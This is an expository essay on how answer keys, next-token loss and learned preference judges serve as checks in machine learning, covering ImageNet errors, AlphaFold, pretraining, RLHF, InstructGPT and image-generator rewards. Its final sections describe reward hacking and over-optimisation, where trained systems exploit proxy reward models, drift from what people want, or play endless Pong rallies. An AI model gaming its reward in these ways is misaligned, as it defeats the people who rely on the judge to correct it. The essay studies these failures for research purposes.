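Wrong labels do more damage to training when the errors form a pattern. Suppose 100 photographs show similar tabbies, and 70 are labelled "tabby" while the other 30 have random other labels. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies, so the network will learn to give "tabby" a probability of 0.70. Its top answer will be right every time, although 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. But if 60 of the 100 are labelled "tiger cat", its top answer will be "tiger cat", and more photographs labelled the same way would reinforce this error.

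ImageNet has errors of both kinds, and its "tiger cat" category has the second. The category should contain striped domestic cats, but Kisel and colleagues found many photos of tigers in both the training and validation sets. A separate recognition model classified nearly a quarter of the category's training images as tigers. A network can therefore improve its score by learning to label some tigers "tiger cat".

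In the figures from Volkov and colleagues, the most accurate system, EVA-02, had learned from ImageNet labels. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid label, it agreed with the original label 91.33 per cent of the time. A system that named only things in the picture could have scored at most 91.37 per cent, because the original label was wrong for the rest. Yet EVA-02 was wrong on 8.6 per cent of the same images according to the new labels. By arithmetic, it must have given the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the images where that label was wrong.

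GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model for text and images, scored 78 per cent overall on the new labels, much lower than EVA-02. But it beat EVA-02 by 46 per cent to 36 on images with one valid label that the original key had missed. Part of this advantage may come from the relabelling, since the annotators could see suggestions from similar models.

A claim that a network has beaten people on ImageNet needs some care. Andrej Karpathy, one of the contest's organisers, practised on the categories and had a top-5 error of about 5 per cent in 2014, and networks did better the next year. They agreed with the answer key more often than he did, but the key can be wrong, so they did not necessarily recognise the images better. Someone has to look at the picture again to find out whether a model is right where the key is wrong.

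A check can become unreliable without changing, because the systems it scores have improved. ImageNet's answer key was accurate enough to correctly rank a system with a 15 per cent error rate above one with 26 per cent, but it is a poor guide to whether a system with a 9 per cent error rate is better than one with 10 per cent.

### Protein structures: labels from measurement

ImageNet labels record what people thought they saw, while the labels for protein structure prediction come from physical measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers tried for decades to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. Laboratories can determine the shape by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein, but one structure may take months or years.

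Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested predictions of protein structure every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The main score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 scores about 84.

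At the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92, far ahead of every other team. John Jumper and colleagues had trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 structures. They also built in a lot of knowledge about protein geometry and evolution, so AlphaFold 2 only partly supports Sutton's argument. It is better evidence for the importance of the answer key, which experimental scientists had spent some fifty years assembling.

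Measured labels aren't perfect either. Researchers have to fit a model of the atoms to the X-ray data, and a protein in a crystal may differ from the same protein in a cell. But the data can show that a prediction is better than anything people had come up with. Andrei Lupas, one of the 2020 assessors, and his group had failed for about ten years to interpret their X-ray data on one protein. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they solved the structure in half an hour, and the old data confirmed it. If a vision system disagrees with every labeller about whether a toy gun counts as a gun, no data can show that it is right.

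Whether AlphaFold fits the strong form of the claim depends on what "cheap" means. Each protein structure was expensive to measure, but training could compare millions of predictions with the stored answers with very little computation. AlphaFold counts against the claim if "cheap" refers to obtaining the answers, but fits it if the word refers only to checking each attempt. In the second sense, a field without a cheap check could sometimes create one by paying for a large archive of answers in advance.

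### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent vision systems need far fewer labels to learn what images look like. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) trained on about 1.7 billion images without any labels, partly by learning to give similar internal descriptions to different crops of the same photograph. Because these descriptions don't come with names, researchers still train a final layer on labelled examples to turn them into ImageNet categories. Other systems learn from photographs paired with text that people wrote on the web for other reasons.

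Meta's Omnilingual ASR (2025) handles more than 1,600 languages. Meta first trained a large network on speech without transcripts, then on transcribed recordings, some of which it paid local speakers to provide. For Granary, a 2025 collection of speech in 25 European languages, Nvidia and its partners used existing systems to write transcripts and automatic filters to discard bad ones. Evaluating a system by word error rate still requires a trusted transcript, because a score based on a machine's transcript would measure agreement with that machine.

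Machines are also taking over some of the labelling. In relabelling ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues concluded that a language model that accepts images labels them better on its own than untrained crowd workers do, and that trained people using such a model do better than either. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time and correctly rejected it the rest of the time.

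Their seven annotators could not finish the instructions before starting the work. The first version required them to mark every object in a photograph, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight. Questions about toys and faces in mirrors led to new rules halfway through. The annotators then had to go back over images they had already labelled, and they were still doing so in August 2026.

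## Language models: is next-token prediction a form of checking?

Training on labels is limited by how many labels people are willing to write. Language models avoid this limit in *pretraining*, the first stage of their training, because ordinary text supplies the answers. A model reads a passage up to some point and predicts what comes next, and a program compares the prediction with what the author wrote. Pretraining is probably the biggest success of general methods so far, so the claim that such methods need verifiable rewards depends heavily on whether this comparison counts as checking.

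### Next-token loss

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it puts out a probability for every token that could come next. *Next-token loss* is the penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually follows. For a text of *T* tokens,

loss = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> ln P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

where P is the probability the model gave to token *t* after reading the tokens before it. This is the formula for image labels again, with the next token in place of the label.

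Suppose a text begins "The nurse washed her hands". After "The nurse washed", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.5, and after "her" it gives "hands" 0.8. The penalties are −ln 0.5 = 0.69 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the text had "car" in place of "hands", and the model had given "car" a probability of 0.01, the second penalty would have been 4.61.

Under logarithmic loss, a model does best on average when its probabilities match how often each word actually comes next. Suppose 70 per cent of texts continue a phrase with word A and 30 per cent with word B. A model that gives A the probability *p* and B the probability 1 − *p* has an average loss of −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = 0.7.

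| Probability given to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true frequency, and both hedging and overconfidence increase it. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The effect extends beyond single words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. When models that had only been through pretraining were 70 per cent confident, for example, they were right about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers propose that if such a model were right only 60 per cent of the time at that confidence, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and training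 usually makes such easy improvements. Confidence no longer matched accuracy after reinforcement learning for following instructions, or when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Next-token loss takes very little work to compute because the text already contains the right answer. Nobody can dispute which token came next, as they might dispute whether a photograph shows a canoe. Text in any language can be used, and every token gives some feedback. A model can lower its loss by memorising the training text, but researchers can also measure the loss on text it has never seen, where a low loss requires good predictions. The loss is therefore a reliable check on how well a model predicts text.

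### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that next-token loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula that researchers still use as a reference:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become, because nobody can fully predict what an author will write. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Both exponents were around 0.3, so ten times as much data roughly halves the last term. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation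 but on less text.

These curves added to the bitter lesson a forecast of how much a given increase in computation would lower the loss. But people don't use a model for its loss. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the approach to models that are later trained with reinforcement learning. With the amount of reinforcement learning held fixed, models with a lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards, and those that had seen more text improved faster as reinforcement learning continued. The fitted law implies that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of the computing budget as that budget grows, while the best amount of text for a given pretraining budget stays close to Hoffmann's figure. So pretraining loss helps predict later performance, at least on tasks that have their own reward.

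### What the loss leaves unchecked

Suppose 30 per cent of the texts on the subject falsely claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model with the lowest loss will give that claim a probability of 30 per cent. A model that gave it only 1 per cent would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.39 instead of 0.61, as in the table above, and training would push it back towards 30 per cent.

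That 30 per cent is an average over all kinds of text. The claim is rare in astronomy textbooks and common in lists of fun facts, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to distinguish between kinds of text. To predict what careful writers will write, it may have to learn which claims are true. But the loss doesn't favour the careful writer's version when the context doesn't show who is writing.

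Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth when frequency doesn't. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 per cent, though three smaller models gave it less than half. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, no model in the main test favoured the correct solution, and its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. Training did favour the truth over a false rule of a different design, but Krestnikov could not establish why. His models were tiny by current standards, but the result fits the Great Wall example, because a popular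 myth is more like a consistent false rule than a set of random errors.

The loss also doesn't measure whether a text is useful or what happens when someone acts on it. If a forum post recommends a treatment for back pain, a model lowers its loss by predicting the recommendation, whether or not the treatment worked. The same is true if the post is rude or dangerous.

Researchers at Meta tried to build some of these missing standards into pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) cut documents into passages of 128 tokens. For each passage, a stronger model judged the original text, an improved rewrite and the trainee's own attempts on quality, safety or factual accuracy. The trainee then learned from the winners. In a model with 1.4 billion weights that had already been through ordinary pretraining, this improved factual accuracy by 36 per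 cent and safety by 18.5 per cent compared with continued ordinary pretraining. Its writing won up to 86 per cent of comparisons with the baseline's. These gains suggest that ordinary pretraining had left a lot unchecked, but achieving them meant replacing an exact check with another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

### Sutton and Patel on ground truth

In a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that language models have no *ground truth*, meaning no independent fact to check their output against. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model in a conversation gets no such signal, so in his view there is "no right thing to say". He added that language models have no goal, and that a system without a goal has no sense of better or worse.

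Patel replied that predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise is "literally what next token prediction is". Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, while a real prediction is about what the world will do in response. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the model's goal, Sutton objected that predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

Patel describes pretraining accurately. Surprise is commonly measured as −ln P, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next word in the text is a fact that doesn't depend on the model. Sutton's distinction between what to say and what the world does is also less sharp than he suggests, because text records many consequences of actions. For example, someone on a programming forum might post a command, and the next post might contain the error message it produced. A model that predicts the message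 has predicted what a computer did in response to an action.

But these are the results of other people's actions, and only the ones they chose to write about. The training text never shows what would have followed from a command the model wrote itself. The model's weights also usually stay fixed once people start using it, so a user's unexpected reply doesn't update them as an unexpected token would have in training.

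Sutton is also right that the loss doesn't define a right thing to say. It scores probabilities, and a model that gives two continuations 70 and 30 per cent may have the best possible score without any basis for choosing between them. Picking the likelier one would be a sensible rule for trivia, but somebody has to add that rule. In the terms of Sutton's verification principle, pretraining checks a model's forecasts of text, and it checks the model's statements about the world only where the two coincide.

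The dispute over goals is harder to settle because the two men use "goal" differently. Sutton requires a goal to involve changing the world, and pretraining has no such goal. He made an exception for mathematics, accepting that a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

### Rogers and the dependence on human text

Next-token prediction is scored against text, and people wrote nearly all of it. In her article for ICLR Blogposts, Anna Rogers uses this to argue that language models are not a clear example of the bitter lesson. Much like Brooks on image labels, she argues that human knowledge has moved into the data. She thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A game program can generate as much data as it needs, choose which positions to study, and rely on every result being equally sound, whereas text has to be written by someone, and its quality depends on why they wrote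 it.

In her view, scaling has therefore increased the dependence on human knowledge. She says developers now select training text for its effect on particular benchmarks. She compares this with the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples for each rule. She argues that text from another model doesn't reduce this dependence, because that model learned from people too. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

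Rogers already grants that the method is still general in that researchers did not write the text or decide what a model should take from it. This is the loophole she describes, so a model that learned to predict human text without training on any would be stronger evidence against her argument.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of this. Two networks start with random weights. A generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and a learner predicts their output using ordinary next-token loss. The generator earns a reward for output that would push the learner's weights in the direction they have been moving over the second half of training so far. The paper also considers rewarding output that is hard to predict, but a program can produce that by printing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

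The learner's loss on English text, images, speech and music fell predictably as computation increased, although it wasn't trained on any of these. The loss fell much more slowly when the learner was trained on programs drawn at random from the same language. The learner also learned new tasks from examples in its input. Given pairs of numbers with their sums, it first copied earlier bytes, then made less confident predictions when copying failed, and was adding correctly after about eight examples. Its predictions changed although its weights did not, which counts somewhat against Sutton's remark that language models don't change when something unexpected happens.

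The reply succeeds only in part. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the team used the loss on web text and DNA to choose the training settings. An artificial grammar designed to resemble language prepared models better for text and code. Most importantly, Cowsik and colleagues accept that no amount of this training can supply facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France. Their model learned how to find patterns instead. Rogers's argument is strongest where the goal is to learn human knowledge itself.

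The experiment removed human text from training but kept the next-token loss, which matters for the claim about checking. Some of the benefits of pretraining survived at this small scale, but no comparable result shows them surviving without a good score.

### Turning prediction into a reward

If next-token prediction is a form of checking, it should be usable as a reward, like a win at Go. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Their model writes out its reasoning, predicts the next token or tokens, and receives 1 if the prediction exactly matches the real text and 0 if it doesn't. They call this a verifiable reward. It needs no new labels, and exact matching leaves little room for tricks.

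The experiment started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to predict, so that the training could focus on them. On the hardest tokens in new solutions, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8 per cent, about the level of a model more than twice as large. The original model scored 20.4 per cent with ordinary prediction and only 1.4 per cent when it had to reason first.

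The new model also scored 56.3 per cent on a set of questions with checkable answers, compared with 51.2 for the original, and kept its lead after both had further training on such questions. Ordinary next-token training on the same solutions cut the original's score to 10.7 per cent. That baseline is weak, because it mostly shows that this kind of training can damage a model tuned for reasoning. A harder test would compare the new model with one rewarded for correct final answers to the same 4,428 problems.

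A reward of 1 or 0 also gives a model no incentive to report accurate probabilities. If 70 per cent of texts continue with A, the model gets the highest average reward by always guessing A, and the same would be true at 51 per cent. Exact matching also counts sensible answers as wrong, since a text usually has many valid continuations. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model's candidates to follow "we can go over some" include "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three would make sense, but only the one in the original text is rewarded.

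NVIDIA's method, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe, keeps the probabilities. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before a token, and its reward is the improvement in the prediction:

reward = ln P(next token | text so far, reasoning) − ln P(next token | text so far)

A slowly updated copy of the model, which predicts the next token without the reasoning, provides the second term. If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. On average, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss.

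The table below shows average scores on mathematics and science tests for three versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights. The last column shows their scores after all three had the same further training, which included rewards for correct answers.

| Extra pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token training on the same amount of text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
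| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

Writing out reasoning takes a lot of computation, so the team also ran a comparison that matched computation by giving ordinary training 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher, 43.4 to 38.0. It also outscored the team's own run of Reinforcement Pre-Training at equal computation, 42.9 to 35.7. With further training, RLP's lead over ordinary training in the table shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. In a 12-billion-weight model, a lead of 18.5 points over the original shrank to 2.8. The later stages of training would have produced much of RLP's early gain without it.

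NVIDIA's team calls its reward "verifier-free", although it depends on the same next token that Dong and colleagues treat as the verifier. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) notes that both rewards come from next-token likelihood or correctness. So does the reward in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), where the model has to predict the whole next segment of a text. The teams agree on what the computer compares and disagree only about whether to call the comparison verification.

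Work in 2026 has concentrated on making the training signal more informative. *LoopRPT* (2026) directs training towards hard tokens, because easy ones would otherwise dominate the feedback. *Golden Goose* (2026) converts textbooks and other text without checkable answers into tasks that a program can score. The program checks whether an answer matches the source, so if a textbook is wrong, the program marks the wrong answer as correct.

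### Does the loss count as a verifier?

A verifier scores a proposed result without a fresh human judgement. Next-token loss meets that definition if the result is a prediction of text. Pretraining then fits the strong form of the claim, since a general method succeeded where results could be evaluated reliably and with few resources. But on this reading the claim excludes so little that it is hardly worth making. Foreign policy would count as a verifiable field because historians write about it and a model can predict their sentences, and so would almost anything else that leaves a written record.

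The alternative is to judge the loss by what people wanted from these models, such as translation, explanation and advice, none of which it scores. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate French into English after seeing a few examples in its input, even though nobody had scored a translation during its training and judging one properly takes a reader of both languages. On this view, pretraining is the largest counterexample to the strong form.

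A defender could answer that people had already done the evaluating. The web contains many good translations because people who knew both languages wrote and published them, much as laboratories had built the archive of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. This is a fair account of GPT-3's success, but it changes the claim to say that general methods need a good score for some task and can pick up other abilities that help with it, even if nobody scores those directly.

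Pretraining is consistent with that narrower claim. The claim also suggests that pretraining will help least where the record contains few good examples or doesn't show which ones were good. For example, a model can learn from thousands of earlier proposals how to write a convincing proposal for reforming a school system, but it can learn which reforms worked only to the extent that somebody measured the results and recorded them correctly.

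## Chat assistants and image generators: judges trained on human preferences

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. People wanted an assistant that would answer the question instead. No program can check whether an explanation is helpful or a picture is attractive, yet chat assistants and image generators both improved greatly from 2022 onwards. This improvement is the main historical evidence against the claim that general methods need a verifier.

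Developers trained many of these systems against a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model's predictions serve as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, argues for the method partly on the assumption that people can often evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce it. If so, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves.

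### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The reward model learned from these choices and scored everything else the program did, so people judged less than 1 per cent of its behaviour. The program trained to raise its predicted score while people compared new clips of its latest behaviour.

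Most of the tasks had a known score, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program never passed the first level of Q\*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a program that used the same learning method with the game's real score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the real score gave that second program little to learn from. MuZero had a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro, people gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, which shows that an approximate judge can be more useful than an exact score if it rewards partial progress.

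The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time, and they judged the result by watching it.

In another test, all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the task, and nobody was judging the program's new behaviour to correct the model.

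### How comparisons become a score

Christiano's team turned choices into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If outputs A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores predict an even split. A score gap of 1.2 in A's favour predicts that people will choose A about 77 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95 per cent. The training loss is −ln P for the output the person chose. With a gap of 1.2, the loss is 0.26 if the person chose A. If they chose B, it is 1.46, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

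Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged. So if someone picks the better of two bad answers, the model learns which one they preferred but not that both are bad.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in four steps.

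1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. They had made up most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned to predict the comparisons.
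4. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step included a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first step:

reward = r − β ln(P<sub>new</sub> / P<sub>start</sub>)

Here r is the reward model's score, P<sub>new</sub> and P<sub>start</sub> are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an ordinary answer scores 2.0. If training has made that answer eight times as likely, its reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 2.08, or about 1.8. Suppose some flattering nonsense scores 3.0, but the starting model would almost never have written it. If training has made it a billion times as likely, its reward is about 0.9. The penalty uses the starting model as a rough guide to where the reward model's scores can be trusted.

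Labellers compared the models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat a model trained only on the first step, imitation, in about 73 per cent of comparisons, so training with the learned judge improved on imitation alone.

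The labellers had helped to define what counted as good, so they were likely to favour InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 72 per cent of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from and about 70 per cent of those made by others. The labellers agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time.

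The InstructGPT team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks that favour tasks a program can score, such as classification. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of reward, because the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitation and from a narrower range of prompts. But it does show that training on many checkable tasks could be less useful than training on the tasks customers wanted with a fallible judge.

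### Image generators

Most image generators of this period were *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and, guided by a written prompt, remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In pretraining, they learn to remove noise that a program has added to real pictures. As with next-token loss, the original data supply the answer, and the score may not measure what people care about. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that fitting these models more closely to the probabilities of real images often makes their pictures look worse.

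In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a reward model of the same name for images. Over two months, trained annotators ranked images for 8,878 prompts, which gave about 137,000 comparisons. The model agreed with people on 65 per cent of new pairs, the same rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. It also ranked six image generators in the same order as the researchers did.

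They then used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways. Their method, ReFL, works out which small changes to a picture would raise its score and adjusts the generator to make them. A rival method, RAFT, generates pictures, keeps the ones with the highest scores, trains on them and repeats. People ranked the results on 466 prompts from real users.

| Training method | Comparisons won against the original model |
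|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% |

ReFL improved the pictures modestly, while each round of RAFT training against the same judge made them worse. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and the limited quality of the pictures that RAFT trains on.

Black and colleagues trained an image generator with reinforcement learning, treating each step of noise removal as an action and rewarding the finished picture. One reward came from a program trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive pictures are. The highest-rated pictures in that program's training data were mostly artworks, and the generator, which had produced realistic photographs of animals, began producing artistic drawings, although nobody had asked for them. For another reward, a second model described each picture, and a program compared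 the description with the prompt. The original generator had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from, but training on other animals and activities helped it with this one. These pictures also became more like cartoons, perhaps because cartoons were easier for the describing model to recognise.

They left over-optimisation to others, and it has remained a problem. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) lists over-optimisation and loss of variety as the two main ways such training fails. Its pictures from two older methods, including Black's, had to come from the last version saved before the model collapsed.

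### Diffusion-DPO and its successors

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each output's score with β ln(P<sub>new</sub> / P<sub>start</sub>), which measures how much more likely training has made that output. If someone preferred picture A to picture B, training raises the probability of A relative to B. A diffusion model can't easily calculate the probability of a whole picture, so Diffusion-DPO, by Bram Wallace and colleagues, compares how well the new and starting models remove noise from each picture. According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), they used it to train the image generator SDXL on a public collection of over 851,000 human comparisons. A version trained on an AI system's preferences did about as well.

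*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares Diffusion-DPO with a successor, DMPO. On prompts from the same public collection, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.51 for SDXL to 0.76 with Diffusion-DPO and 0.86 with DMPO. A separate score for attractiveness was 5.99 for both SDXL and Diffusion-DPO, and slightly lower, 5.94, for DMPO. Learned judges can therefore give conflicting assessments of whether a generator has improved. In a comparison run by DMPO's developers, people preferred its pictures to those of every rival on three different questions.

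By 2025, programs could check some parts of a picture. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from that year, used an object detector to check whether the right objects appeared in the right number, colours and positions. Its developers reported that accuracy on this test, GenEval, rose from 63 to 95 per cent. Another reward came from software that read any words in the picture and compared them with the prompt. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a successor, TempFlow-GRPO, at 97 per cent after about two thirds as many training steps, though the figures come from separate papers with different test conditions. These large gains on checkable features fit the weak form of the claim, that progress is faster where checking is better. Learned judges are still needed to assess whether a picture is attractive, because a picture can show the correct number of apples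 and still be unattractive.

Researchers have become more careful to test a generator with a different judge from the one that trained it. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) trains generators on other scores and tests them with ImageReward. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) trains three recent generators on one preference model and tests them on 400 new prompts with four other scores from learned judges. This catches tricks that work on only one judge, but it can miss tricks that exploit faults the judges share. Human tests can also be limited. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only person who compared the pictures was one of the paper's authors.

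### Measuring over-optimisation

A defender of the strong form can reply that a learned judge is a weak verifier, which works only while nobody optimises against it very hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much optimisation is too much. Using people as judges would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the one from InstructGPT, with 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from most of these labels. The researchers then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

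They did this in two ways. The first was *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The second was reinforcement learning, usually without the drift penalty. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model using the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(P<sub>new</sub> / P<sub>start</sub>) over the new model's answers. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 6, and best-of-60,000 about 10.

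In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model's score is 0. The constant α determines the early gain, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty above, determines how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

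Part of the gap between the two scores is ordinary noise, as in the water pump example. This noise would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the proxy is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after the extra words stop helping.

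### Moving the turning point

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where the gold score is β*d*. Larger proxies had a lower β and nearly the same α. With invented values and α = 1, a small improvement in β makes a large difference:

| β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
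| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

In this example, the better judge allows nearly three times as much drift, but the best achievable result improves by only about a third. Reducing β is also hard because it fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each further reduction required multiplying the number of weights in the proxy.

More comparisons helped too. With fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going over the same ones four times gave no benefit. Gao and colleagues found no equally neat formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returns to this problem and examines how far training should let a model drift for a given number of comparisons.

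The drift penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping by hand, without raising the peak. Gao's team warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger language model gained less from training and reached its peak at almost the same drift. Collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model partway through should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao's team calculate that dividing the same drift into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score, up to some unknown limit on *k*. This is consistent with Pong, where the program went wrong when people stopped judging its new behaviour.

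Dropping the reward model does not remove the problem, although *FAIL* (2026) describes DPO-style training as a way to reduce reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

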